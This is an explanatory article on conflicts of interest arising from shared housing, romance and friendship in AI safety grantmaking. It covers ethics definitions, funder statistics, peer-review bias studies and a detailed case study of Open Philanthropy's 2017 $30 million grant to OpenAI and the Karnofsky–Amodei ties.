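# Conflicts of interest from shared housing and relationships in AI safety funding

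## What a conflict of interest is, and who funds AI safety

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Philanthropists pay for much of it, and some of the people who hand out their money have lived with, dated, married or been close friends with the people who receive it. The best-documented example dates from March 2017, when Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit AI laboratory. Open Philanthropy is a grantmaking organisation that mainly spends the money of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Near the foot of its public page about the grant, it disclosed that the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were its technical advisors and lived in the same house as its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky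 was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

The disclosure drew attention because of the people involved and the size of the grant. Karnofsky ran the funder, two of his housemates worked for the recipient, and the grant came with a seat for him on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected readers to wonder why the grant was so much larger than its others in the field. In the blog post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman called it the organisation's largest grant ever and described the money as the price of the board seat. The two-sentence disclosure shows that there was a conflict of interest, but not whether it led anyone to make a bad decision.

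### Defining the conflict

Much of the careful thinking about conflicts of interest comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers often have dealings with drug companies. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* gives a definition that a committee of the US Institute of Medicine developed in 2009. Someone has a conflict of interest when their circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence their professional judgment about a primary one. The primary interest is the purpose of the job. For a grantmaker, meaning anyone who investigates, recommends or votes on grants, paid or unpaid, it is to spend the donor's money where it does the most good. Secondary interests include money, promotion and recognition, and the committee also named favours to friends and family. Most of these interests are respectable. It is reasonable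 to want a housemate to find work, for example, but this creates a conflict of interest if the same person decides whether to pay for that work.

Under this definition, a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest sways anyone, and regardless of how honest the person is. The US federal rule on officials' impartiality, the Office of Government Ethics' *Personal and business relationships* (2025), expressly makes an employee's reputation for integrity irrelevant.

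People with conflicts often protest that they would never let a private interest affect them, or that critics should look at their decisions instead. The committee answered that outsiders can rarely establish a motive, and that a serious attempt to do so would intrude on many people's privacy. It also answered that most people affected by the decisions lack the knowledge to judge them, that experts may be able to judge them only after the damage is done, and that many decisions are close calls with plausible reasons on either side.

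That last point applies fairly strongly to AI safety, where funders commonly practise hits-based giving, accepting many failed grants for a few very large successes. EA Funds, which runs several donor-supported grant funds, told donors in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) to expect little or no return from most of its early-stage grants. A failed grant to a friend would therefore look much like any other failed grant.

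Conflicts also vary in severity, which the committee measured by the likelihood of undue influence and the seriousness of the possible harm. Long, close relationships and wide discretion raise the likelihood, and effective independent review reduces the harm. Grantmakers in AI safety have wide discretion. At Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator, according to the organization's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

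Funders often distinguish between "actual" and "perceived" conflicts, and Open Philanthropy's conflict policy used both words in its definition. A perceived conflict is a tie that a reasonable outsider would suspect of affecting a decision. The Institute of Medicine committee disliked the distinction because it encourages the idea that a conflict is actual only once somebody has favoured a friend, which would be something worse, such as misconduct or a kickback. The committee also objected that the distinction exposes people to accusations based only on uninformed suspicion. The federal rule partly addresses this second concern because its standard is the view of a "reasonable person with knowledge of the relevant facts".

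The distinction still has some use. A grantmaker who secretly dates an applicant has a conflict that no outsider perceives. In other cases, a funder sets out to fix appearances. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to AI safety projects, closed it in August 2026 and sent most of the remaining money through Lightcone Commons, a grant platform that one of them, Oliver Habryka, had recently started. According to their announcement, *Closing the LTFF* (2026), Lightcone waived its 5% fees on the transfer "to avoid any perception of conflict of interest".

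Those fees were a financial interest, and conflict rules in most fields concentrate on money. The committee's reason for this focus was that money is easier to measure than friendship, and so easier to regulate fairly, not that it necessarily corrupts more. Financial interests are also easier to get rid of. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, would by default keep no stake in the for-profit AI companies they invest in. They give the equity to the Against Malaria Foundation, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), so that their AI policy grants stay independent of any financial interest in the companies affected. A grantmaker cannot dispose of a friendship or a marriage this way, so the remaining options are disclosure (telling colleagues or the public about the tie) and recusal (stepping out of the decision).

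### Housemates, partners, friends and partners' employers

Personal ties vary in strength and in how easily an outsider could confirm them, and funders' rules treat them differently for that reason.

It is much easier to establish that two people share a home than how loyal they are to each other. A group house, where several unrelated adults live together, may contain lifelong friends or people who barely talk. The federal rule covers every member of an official's household, regardless of how close they are. *Request for Feedback*, a February 2020 draft policy from the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, was less strict and allowed a fund manager to vote on a housemate's grant as long as the fund made the tie public.

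They were stricter about romantic partners, and treated a current relationship, or one that had ended within the past year, as sufficient reason for recusal. The Department of the Interior's *Love (and Ethics) is in the Air* explains that federal ethics rules are stricter about an official's spouse than about an unmarried partner who lives with the official. A partner who lives elsewhere is not on the federal list of covered relationships, although officials in doubt can still ask for a ruling.

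Close friendship is the hardest of these ties to define. The federal list omits it too, but the rule includes an example in which a Defense Department employee leads the testing of a new jet engine that their lifelong best friend is responsible for promoting. The employee could justifiably conclude that a reasonable person would doubt the employee's impartiality. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers did not count ordinary friends, and their guideline for a close friend was someone with whom a fund manager had spent about four hours a month over the past year, alone or in a small group.

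A grantmaker with no connection to an organisation's leaders may still have a partner who works there. The conflict is then both personal and financial, because the grant may pay the partner's salary. Open Philanthropy gave the example of a team member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee (a person or organisation that receives a grant). The partner's job also matters. In another of the federal examples, an official who tests a contractor's avionics learns that their adult child has joined the contractor's human resources division. The official may reasonably continue, since the child's work is unrelated to the equipment. At a small AI safety nonprofit, a partner's job is less likely to be separate from the grant, because a single grant may cover most of the staff.

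A single case can involve several kinds of conflict. In 2017 Dario Amodei worked for OpenAI, a grantee of Open Philanthropy, and was also an adviser to Open Philanthropy. He shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy and was engaged to Amodei's sister.

### The main funders

How much a conflict of interest matters depends partly on where else an applicant could get money. Manifund, which runs an open grants platform, keeps a list of thirteen AI safety funders. Its figures are estimates, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

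| Funder | Main source of money | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $409 million | $1 billion |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35 million | $64 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund, and its successor from August 2026 | Many donors | $1.2 million | $4 million |
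| All thirteen funders on the list | | about $566 million | about $1.85 billion |

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the listed money in 2025 and should supply about 54% in 2026. Its own count for 2025 is lower, at $351 million, but covers only technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Its funding has since grown very fast, and in August 2026 alone it committed $352 million to the same work. Most of its money still comes from one couple, through Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says that other donors contributed just over $200 million in a year when the organisation directed more than $1 billion to all its causes.

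Moskovitz's money also reaches the field through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began in 2019 as a vehicle for Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In the fund's main 2026 round, Moskovitz put up $29 million of the $63 million recommended. Part-time recommenders evaluate the organisations, and there were twelve of them in 2025, according to the fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes how the recommenders and the funder estimate numerically how much good additional money would do at each organisation, and how the fund derives its recommendations from those estimates. Two of the twelve recommenders in 2026 were anonymous, so outsiders cannot check them for ties.

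The Long-Term Future Fund was always far smaller by comparison. From 2017 it made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million in total. Its annual giving had fallen from $5–6 million to $1.2 million before it closed. It matters here because few other funders were active in AI safety when it started, and because many of its grants went to individuals, for whom a few tens of thousands of dollars could determine whether they worked in the field. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, began with about $1 million.

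AI safety is becoming somewhat less dependent on Coefficient Giving. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, but Manifund expects $250 million from it in 2026, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, has aimed for $200 million. More money may come from people who grew rich at AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a forecast by Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Applicants would then have more places to seek funding, and many safety researchers would have former colleagues as donors.

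### Why ties are common

The number of people who decide on grants has grown much more slowly than the money. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving, a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Manifund estimates that Coefficient has the equivalent of 75 full-time staff working on AI safety. Longview has about 18, and the Transformative AI Fund has one.

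AI safety grantmakers and their applicants often come from the same circles. The field recruited heavily from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most useful ways of doing good, and from the rationalist community, which grew up around online writing about reasoning and the dangers of AI. Both have a large presence in the San Francisco Bay Area, where group houses are common, and people may live together years before one of them applies to the other for money. The *EA Forum moderator conflict of interest policy*, written for the movement's main online forum, describes the community as "fairly densely connected". The Long-Term Future Fund's managers expected a significant fraction of their grants to go to people or organisations they already had some relationship with. Their draft policy advised fund managers to consider disclosing week-long silent meditation retreats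 they had attended with an applicant.

Being in the same city reinforces this. Open Philanthropy and OpenAI were both in San Francisco in 2017, and Open Philanthropy counted the "informal relationships" between their staff as an advantage of its grant to OpenAI because they would help the two communicate. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants on a large scale in 2026, moved its headquarters to San Francisco that year and is building a campus there for more than 200 people.

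People also move between making grants and doing the work that grants fund, or do both at once. The Long-Term Future Fund deliberately relied on part-time managers who spent most of their working week on the same kinds of project that they funded. Lowe Lundin, who heads its successor, used to run AI grantmaking at another funder, the Astralis Foundation, and also evaluates applications for Lightcone Commons. Michael Belinsky left the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, a science foundation, for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. Coefficient Giving now encourages staff at leading AI companies to leave and start safety organisations, which it may then fund. These moves and dual roles are professional and imply no private relationship, but they make it quite likely that a grantmaker already knows an applicant. Funders regard such acquaintance as useful knowledge, and Open Philanthropy's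 *Relationship Disclosure Policy* argues that refusing every grant with a personal connection would mean giving up "some of our best chances at impact".

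## How a personal tie can change a funding decision

A friendship between a grantmaker and an applicant can affect a grant well before anyone votes on it, and for years afterwards. Suppose a researcher wants $60,000 for a year of AI safety work, and one of the grantmakers at a small fund used to be their housemate.

### From first contact to renewal

The researcher first has to find out that there is money to apply for. Most funds advertise, but a grantmaker's former housemate may also hear that the fund has money left this quarter, which problems its staff are excited about, or what a good application looks like. *'Are you siding with a personality or the grant proposal?'* reports that members of science grant panels thought serving on a panel gave people some advantage in their own grant applications, and that some valued it for teaching them to write better ones. A grantmaker can easily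 pass that knowledge on to friends.

A grantmaker's remark that a project sounds fundable is also valuable encouragement, because an application takes days of work and often fails. Strangers don't get this encouragement, and those who believe that a fund mostly supports its friends may not bother to apply. Danielle Li, an economist who studied grants at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), is concerned that researchers who expect bias against their field or institution will put less effort into their research and applications (Love, *When the Experts Are Biased*). In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li adds that a "very clubby" field may put some students off entering it. People who never apply don't appear in a fund's records, so nobody can detect this loss by comparing successful applicants with rejected ones.

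The fund will probably want someone to vouch for the researcher. The grantmaker may do it personally, or the researcher may name mutual friends as referees. In *Gender and other potential biases in peer review*, Severin, Martins and colleagues (2020) analysed 38,250 reviews of 12,294 applications to the Swiss National Science Foundation, which at the time let applicants suggest reviewers. The suggested reviewers scored applications 0.53 points higher on a six-point scale than other reviewers did, and the gap was still 0.49 points after adjustment for the research field, the applicant's age and several other factors. The foundation's staff had already excluded anyone who worked at the applicant's institution or had published with the applicant in the past five years, so ordinary conflict checks did not remove the difference. Some of the suggested reviewers may simply have understood the work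 better, and Severin and colleagues did not examine whether the higher scores led to more grants, but the foundation stopped taking suggestions anyway.

Early AI safety projects rarely come with much hard evidence, so funders have to interpret what they have. If an applicant failed to finish an earlier project, a friend at the fund may know that they were ill, or that the problem turned out to be much harder than expected. This may well be true, and a fund that ignored it would judge the application less accurately. But a stranger with the same record and an equally good explanation has nobody at the fund to give it. Reputation can have a similar effect. One panel member in *'Are you siding with a personality or the grant proposal?'* complained that the "major players" get "a really easy run" because everyone assumes they must be good.

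Even a clearly weak application can be hard to refuse. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers listed some reasons in their 2020 draft *LTFF Conflict of Interest Policy*. A fund manager may feel indebted to someone who supported them emotionally at a difficult time, or who once made a large donation to their organisation. The applicant may badly need the money or be just starting a career. Ties can also count against an applicant, and the managers' examples include past quarrels on social media and competition between the applicant's organisation and a fund manager's own project.

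Suppose the researcher gets the grant, has little to show after a year, and asks for more. The grantmaker has two private reasons to agree, because refusing would hurt a friend and mean admitting that the first grant was probably a mistake. Renewal is easy to justify under hits-based giving, because a poor first year is only weak evidence that the project was a bad bet. The researcher can also describe promising unfinished work that nobody else at the fund has seen, and may have left a job to take the grant, which makes it even harder to end the funding.

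### The case for grantmakers who know the applicants

In *Hits-based giving* (2016), published eleven months before the OpenAI grant, Holden Karnofsky argued against avoiding conflicts of interest by leaving decisions to people without friends in the field. He started from expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. A funder that treats the two as equally good can support projects that will probably fail. Karnofsky expected a very small number of projects to account for much or most of Open Philanthropy's impact, so missing one of them could reduce that impact more than funding many failures would.

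Karnofsky also thought that the best projects would often look unpromising to most people at first. One of his examples was the contraceptive pill, which was highly controversial when the philanthropist Katharine McCormick paid for crucial early research. To spot such a project, a funder needs someone who knows the field extremely well, and people usually acquire that knowledge by working in the field and making friends there. Karnofsky used himself as an example. His interest in effective altruism had led him to befriend and live with people who shared it, including some of the people whose opinions he valued most. If he had asked his friends not to advise Open Philanthropy or seek its money, he would have lost their ideas.

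Karnofsky acknowledged a "greatly elevated risk" that staff were not being objective when they could not easily separate the merits of a grant from the relationships around it. His safeguards included telling decision-makers about relevant ties, looking for the best counterarguments, consulting colleagues without such ties, and asking how a relationship might be distorting one's view. After taking these steps, he was still willing to recommend a grant that many of his friends supported and that interested few people outside his circle.

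Closeness also makes mistakes hard to see. Friends who read the same things and talk every evening will often agree, so the support of five of them may be worth little more than one opinion. Some safeguards rely on the person with the tie to notice its influence. Karnofsky wanted few people to make each decision, and hoped eventually to defer to whoever knew most about a cause. By his account, the staff who investigate grants in a field tend to have the deepest social connections there.

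The Long-Term Future Fund had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. One of its managers, replying to comments on the *LTFF Conflict of Interest Policy*, explained that usually only one or two managers knew enough about a project to judge it, and that they were also the most likely to have a conflict. This is partly why recusal became contentious at the fund.

Whether Karnofsky was right depends on two things he did not estimate: how much better a well-connected grantmaker is at recognising strong projects, and how many more weak projects they fund because they like the applicants.

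### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how the two effects trade off. A grantmaker knows 100 applicants. Twenty have strong projects, worth +10 each if funded, and 80 have weak ones, worth −2 each because they waste money and people's time. An outsider who knows none of them funds 60% of the strong projects and 20% of the weak ones, for a total of

12 × 10 − 16 × 2 = 88.

The grantmaker, as an insider, recognises more of the strong projects and funds 90% of them. They also fund some share *f* of the weak ones, out of friendship or misplaced confidence, for a total of

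18 × 10 − 80*f* × 2 = 180 − 160*f*.

The insider does better than the outsider until *f*, the share of friends' weak projects that the insider funds, reaches 57.5%, which is almost three times the outsider's rate.

This result depends heavily on how much harm a weak project does. A weak project might, for example, take up scarce researchers' time or discredit a good idea. If each one subtracts 5 points instead of 2, the outsider scores 40, the insider scores 180 − 400*f*, and the break-even point falls to 35%.

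| Who decides | Share of weak projects funded | Total if a weak project costs 2 | Total if a weak project costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 20% | 88 | 40 |
| Insider | 10% | 164 | 140 |
| Insider | 35% | 124 | 40 |
| Insider | 57.5% | 88 | −50 |
| Insider | 80% | 52 | −140 |

The insider does better when successes are bigger. If a strong project is worth 22 and a weak one costs 2, the insider wins by 236 to 232 even after funding every friend with a weak project. This is roughly Karnofsky's argument that favouritism hardly seems to matter when the hits are big enough.

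But these totals don't account for the budget. At the 57.5% break-even point, the insider makes 64 grants and the outsider makes 28. With a fixed budget, the extra grants to friends displace grants to strangers. Suppose many strangers have also applied, with the same mix of strong and weak projects, and the fund judges them as well as the outsider would. The average grant to a stranger is worth 88 ÷ 28, or about 3.1. Giving that money to a strong friend instead gains about 6.9, and giving it to a weak friend loses about 5.1. The gains from 18 strong friends offset the losses from 24 weak ones, so the insider now breaks even at 30%.

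This 30% does not depend on how valuable the strong projects are or how costly the weak ones are, as long as grants to strangers are worth making on average. The outsider is three times as likely to fund a strong applicant as a weak one. With a fixed budget, the insider has to beat that ratio, and funding 90% of strong applicants and 30% of weak ones only equals it. The possibility of large hits therefore does not justify favouritism at a fund that is turning away good strangers, because some of those strangers would have been hits too.

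Some funders may be limited by grantmakers' time rather than money. Favoring a friend can still displace other applicants, because a grantmaker who spends an afternoon helping a friend improve a weak application has less time to read applications from strangers.

### Studies of reviewers and applicants in science

Public science funders handle enough applications, and keep good enough records, for researchers to estimate some of these effects. In *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (1997), Wennerås and Wold studied the 114 people who applied to the Swedish Medical Research Council for 20 postdoctoral fellowships in 1995. They compared reviewers' ratings of each applicant's scientific competence, on a scale from 0 to 4, with the applicant's publication record. Applicants with a tie to a committee member scored 0.22 points higher than equally productive applicants of the same sex without one.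 The advantage was about as large as that of being a man. To make up for it, an applicant without a tie needed another 67 "impact points", which weight each paper by how often researchers cite its journal. The average applicant had 40 in total.

The council did not allow reviewers to score applicants they had ties to, so the additional points came from the other reviewers. Wennerås and Wold concluded that these neutral reviewers were generous to applicants associated with one of their peers. The neutral reviewers may have hoped for the same treatment in return. *Negotiating science funding*, a study of grants in Kazakhstan, raises the same possibility about committees whose members left the room while their colleagues discussed their applications.

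A more innocent explanation of the Swedish result is that the connected applicants were better in ways their publications did not show. They were more productive on average, although Wennerås and Wold adjusted for that. The estimate is also imprecise, since only about 14 applicants had a tie and the 95% confidence interval runs from 29 to 105 impact points. Still, Sandström and Hällsten (2008) studied Swedish medical research funding again in *Persistent nepotism in peer-review* and reported that the problem persisted.

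Li's study of the NIH, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), is more useful for judging Karnofsky's argument because she tried to separate favouritism from better information. She examined 93,558 applications for the agency's main research grant between 1992 and 2005. She treated a reviewer as connected to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. To measure the quality of all applications, including rejected ones, she counted citations to papers that the applicant published on the same topic within a year of the review, which was generally too soon for the grant to have funded them.

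A biased reviewer should improve the chances of every connected applicant, while a well-informed reviewer should help the good ones and hurt the bad ones. To distinguish the two effects, Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had the same number of connected reviewers but different numbers of connected permanent members. Permanent members have more influence on a committee than temporary members.

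Li found both bias and better information. Each additional connected permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation improvement in application quality. But committees were also better at telling good applications from bad ones when a permanent member worked in the applicant's area. Li estimated that treating connected applicants as strangers would have lowered the quality of NIH-funded research by 2–3%. In the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), she concluded slightly more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

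Her draft also models when a committee should stop listening to a connected reviewer. The committee wants to fund an application if its expected quality is above some threshold *U*. The reviewer gets a private benefit *B* if a connected applicant wins, and so recommends any connected application whose expected quality is above *U* − *B*. If the committee follows this advice, it wrongly funds connected applications whose expected quality is between *U* − *B* and *U*. When *B* is small, the reviewer's knowledge helps more than these mistakes hurt. Once *B* is large enough, the committee does better to ignore the reviewer's advice on connected applicants, and loses the benefit of the reviewer's knowledge.

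The newest large study gives less support to the idea that connected reviewers are better informed. *Homophily in grant evaluations* (Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub, 2026) analysed all 37,073 applications to the European Research Council from 2019 to 2023. It compared different reviewers' scores for the same proposal, adjusting for reviewers who were generous to everyone. In the first round, reviewers who shared both the applicant's citizenship and country of work scored the project 0.16 points higher on a five-point scale. If they had simply known more, they should have given more very low scores as well as more very high ones. They gave more high scores, but there was little sign of more low ones. Adjusting for co-authorship and for how closely the reviewer's research resembled the proposal made no real difference.

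The effect on actual grants is less certain, because each panel makes only one decision on each proposal. Applicants had a 14.2% chance of funding on average, and having one more panel member who shared an applicant's citizenship and country of work was associated with an increase of about one percentage point. The link was clearest in the first round, when panels reject most applicants based on a short proposal.

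Compatriots may never have met, and a reviewer can cite a stranger. A 2012 study by Zinovyeva and Bagues, summarised in *The determinants of academic career advancement* (2018), looked at closer relationships in academic promotions in Spain. Successful candidates with only a weak connection to their evaluators later did better work than those with no connection. Successful candidates with strong ties, such as a former supervisor, a co-author or a colleague from the same university, did worse before and after their promotion. Acquaintance seems to have helped evaluators find strong candidates, while close ties led them to promote more weak ones.

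### Applying this to small private funds

Li's finding is the best evidence for Karnofsky's view, but it is hard to apply to a grantmaker and a housemate. Her connected reviewers had an intellectual interest in the applicant's field, and she quotes one reviewer's attitude as "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science". Grantmakers in AI safety surely have similar biases. A close friendship or shared home adds loyalty but may add little knowledge beyond what a colleague in the same field would have. The Spanish study is closer to this situation, although it concerns professional ties and permanent academic careers.

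The committees were also much larger. An NIH committee typically has 15 to 30 permanent members and 10 to 20 temporary ones, who all vote anonymously on the applications that reach a full discussion. At the Long-Term Future Fund, according to the discussion of the *LTFF Conflict of Interest Policy*, a single manager investigated most grants, with only basic oversight from the others. One person's knowledge can therefore help more at a small fund, but their favouritism can also do more harm.

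NIH applicants also have to present substantial preliminary results, and often apply with nearly complete research. Someone seeking a first AI safety grant may have only an idea and a few references. A friend's private knowledge is more useful in that case, but the other grantmakers have less evidence to check it against.

The Swedish result probably applies best to AI safety funding. Committee members there seem to have favoured applicants with ties to a colleague, even though that colleague could not score them. Managers of a small fund may be friends with one another as well as with applicants, so they would find it at least as awkward to reject a colleague's partner or housemate.

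All of this would be hard to measure at a small fund. Even the Long-Term Future Fund has made only hundreds of grants, far fewer than the number of applications in Li's data, and citations are a poor measure of success for someone who runs a training programme or advises a government. Outsiders would also need the scores of rejected applicants. Wennerås and Wold got the scores they studied only by going to court, under a Swedish law that covers documents held by state and municipal authorities.

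## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI

Statistics don't help much with small private funds, so outsiders have to study individual decisions. The grant to OpenAI is the easiest to study because Open Philanthropy published its reasoning and disclosed the main personal ties, and because journalists and a court looked into OpenAI's early years after it became important.

### Terms and reasoning

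OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership and $10 million a year for three years in general support, which OpenAI could spend on any of its work. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

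Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It wanted a close relationship with one of the few organisations outside universities and government that were trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The organisation also had to employ top researchers and be advancing the state of the art. Only OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, clearly qualified. Open Philanthropy hoped to use a position inside one of them to learn how the field worked, get to know leading researchers and make safety research a more respectable career.

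The grant was far larger than what older AI safety groups received. It was eight times the $3.75 million over three years that Open Philanthropy recommended in 2017 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that had worked on the dangers of advanced AI for many years. MIRI had received $500,000 in 2016, and the increase followed a very positive review of some of its mathematical work by a well-regarded machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research overall, partly because of its own technical advisors' views.

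The two organisations' finances explain some of this gap. Open Philanthropy disliked supplying too much of any organisation's budget, and it expected $1.25 million a year to cover about half of MIRI's. That implies a total budget of roughly $2.5 million, so $10 million a year would have been about four times that. OpenAI had other large donors and could absorb the money.

To explain why influence at OpenAI was worth $30 million, Open Philanthropy argued that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would quite likely be extraordinarily important, with much more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risks. MIRI's small budget does not explain the amount. Open Philanthropy added that communicating its full thinking about the grant's size would be "prohibitively difficult". OpenAI did become extraordinarily important, which lends some support to Karnofsky's view that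 well-connected funders can recognise big opportunities early, although a funder can be right about an organisation's importance and still be wrong to help it.

### The disclosed ties and the missing details

Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisors to the organization and housemates of Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Good Ventures' shorter page about the grant repeats the terms and the case for the partnership but leaves out the relationships. In August 2017, five months after the announcement, Open Philanthropy changed its policy and generally stopped publishing such disclosures.

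Amodei and Christiano's advisory role may matter more than the shared house. Open Philanthropy chose OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading candidates "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", and consulted its advisors again while it discussed the grant. It did not name these advisors. If Amodei and Christiano were among them, two OpenAI employees helped persuade a donor that their employer was one of the most important AI organisations in the world. Their opinion of MIRI would also have been awkward, since MIRI was seeking money from the same budget. If Open Philanthropy didn't consult them, it went without the two advisors who probably knew OpenAI best. Either way, it had some outside opinions, because it also talked to other AI laboratories and to safety organisations.

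Karnofsky's part in the decision is just as unclear. Open Philanthropy did not say whether he recused himself or who gave final approval. The grant investigator, whom Open Philanthropy did not name, reviewed the public explanation, but someone else wrote it. Any staff member who investigated the grant worked for Karnofsky. Because the case for the grant rested on the partnership, the investigator had to estimate how much good Karnofsky would do on OpenAI's board, and it is hard to assess one's own boss frankly.

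Open Philanthropy also presented the ties in a slightly odd order. The "informal relationships" that it counted as an advantage come near the beginning of its explanation, without names. The shared house and the engagement appear only near the end, under a separate heading, with no comment on how they might have affected the decision. OpenAI's staff reviewed the text before it went online.

The published facts don't establish that Karnofsky pushed the grant through, or that Open Philanthropy handled the conflict badly. A colleague with no ties to OpenAI may have made the decision after consulting only independent advisors. But Open Philanthropy gave readers no way to tell. It could have said whether it followed Karnofsky's own safeguards for such cases, such as consulting colleagues who have no such ties.

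### The house on Delano Avenue

Journalists later confirmed the living arrangements. In the Fortune article *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported that Karnofsky and Dario Amodei had been roommates, and that Karnofsky and Daniela lived with Dario while they were engaged. Karen Hao covers the relationship more briefly in *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book *Empire of AI*, where she introduces Karnofsky as Daniela Amodei's future husband. She describes effective altruism in general as a network that "played fast and loose with personal and professional boundaries", but does not apply this criticism to the grant.

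The fullest account is a 2026 Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. They place the group house on Delano Avenue in San Francisco. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders and a friend of Daniela's from their time at the payments company Stripe, often visited. He had tried to recruit Dario and another housemate for OpenAI's founding team in 2015. Karnofsky got Brockman interested in parts of effective altruism.

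In early 2016, Brockman discussed how AI should be developed with Karnofsky and Dario Amodei at the house. Brockman argued that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers had to tell all Americans what was coming. Karnofsky and Dario thought it might be unwise to broadcast the most dramatic predictions, and Dario wanted to inform the government first on sensitive matters. Dario joined OpenAI a few months later.

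So Karnofsky had a social connection to Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, as well as to two of its researchers, about a year before the grant. Open Philanthropy did not mention Brockman in its disclosure. Many conflict rules would not have required it to, since he was a friend of Karnofsky's fiancée. The visits support Karnofsky's argument that friendships give a grantmaker useful knowledge, because he had heard Brockman defend his views at length and had disagreed with him. They also mean that Karnofsky formed at least some of his impressions of OpenAI at home, among people who worked there or soon would. Hagey and Jin reported no conversation at the house about the grant.

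### From the grant to Anthropic

Karnofsky's conflict of interest changed after 2017 because his fiancée, Daniela Amodei, married him and then joined OpenAI while he was on its board. The dates below come mainly from Hagey and Jin. R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026) also puts her arrival about two years after her brother's.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2016 | Dario Amodei leaves Google for OpenAI |
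| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy announces the grant, and Karnofsky joins OpenAI's board |
| 2017 | Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei marry |
| About 2018 | Daniela Amodei joins OpenAI, where she works on engineering management and recruiting, and later co-leads its language model project |
| 2019 | Dario Amodei, until then research director, becomes vice president of research |
| Late 2020 | Both Amodeis leave OpenAI with nearly a dozen colleagues |
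| 2021 | They announce Anthropic, a rival AI company, and Karnofsky leaves OpenAI's board |

A nonprofit's board supervises its executives, so Karnofsky now had a duty to oversee an organisation in which his wife and brother-in-law held senior jobs. In November 2019, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, emailed the board about Dario's promotion. He wrote that Dario would report directly to him, would receive the same publicity as two of the founders, and had agreed not to disparage projects he didn't believe in.

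Relations then broke down. According to Hagey and Jin, Altman accused Dario and Daniela of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, which they denied. The New York Times, quoted in Willison's *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, reported that Dario and other researchers asked the board to remove Altman before they left to found Anthropic. It cited three people familiar with the attempt, which failed. Karnofsky was a director throughout this period. It is not public how he responded or whether he stayed out of discussions that involved his family. By then, an OpenAI executive could reasonably have doubted his impartiality even if the original grant had been faultless.

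Karnofsky left OpenAI's board citing a potential conflict of interest, because his wife was helping to start Anthropic. In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Loeber reconstructed the board's membership from tax filings and old copies of OpenAI's website, and dates the resignation to autumn 2021. OpenAI made no announcement at the time, but Karnofsky's name disappeared from the website's list of directors between October and November. If Loeber's date is right, Karnofsky remained a director for most of a year after his wife had left OpenAI to build a competitor. In 2025 he went to work for Anthropic.

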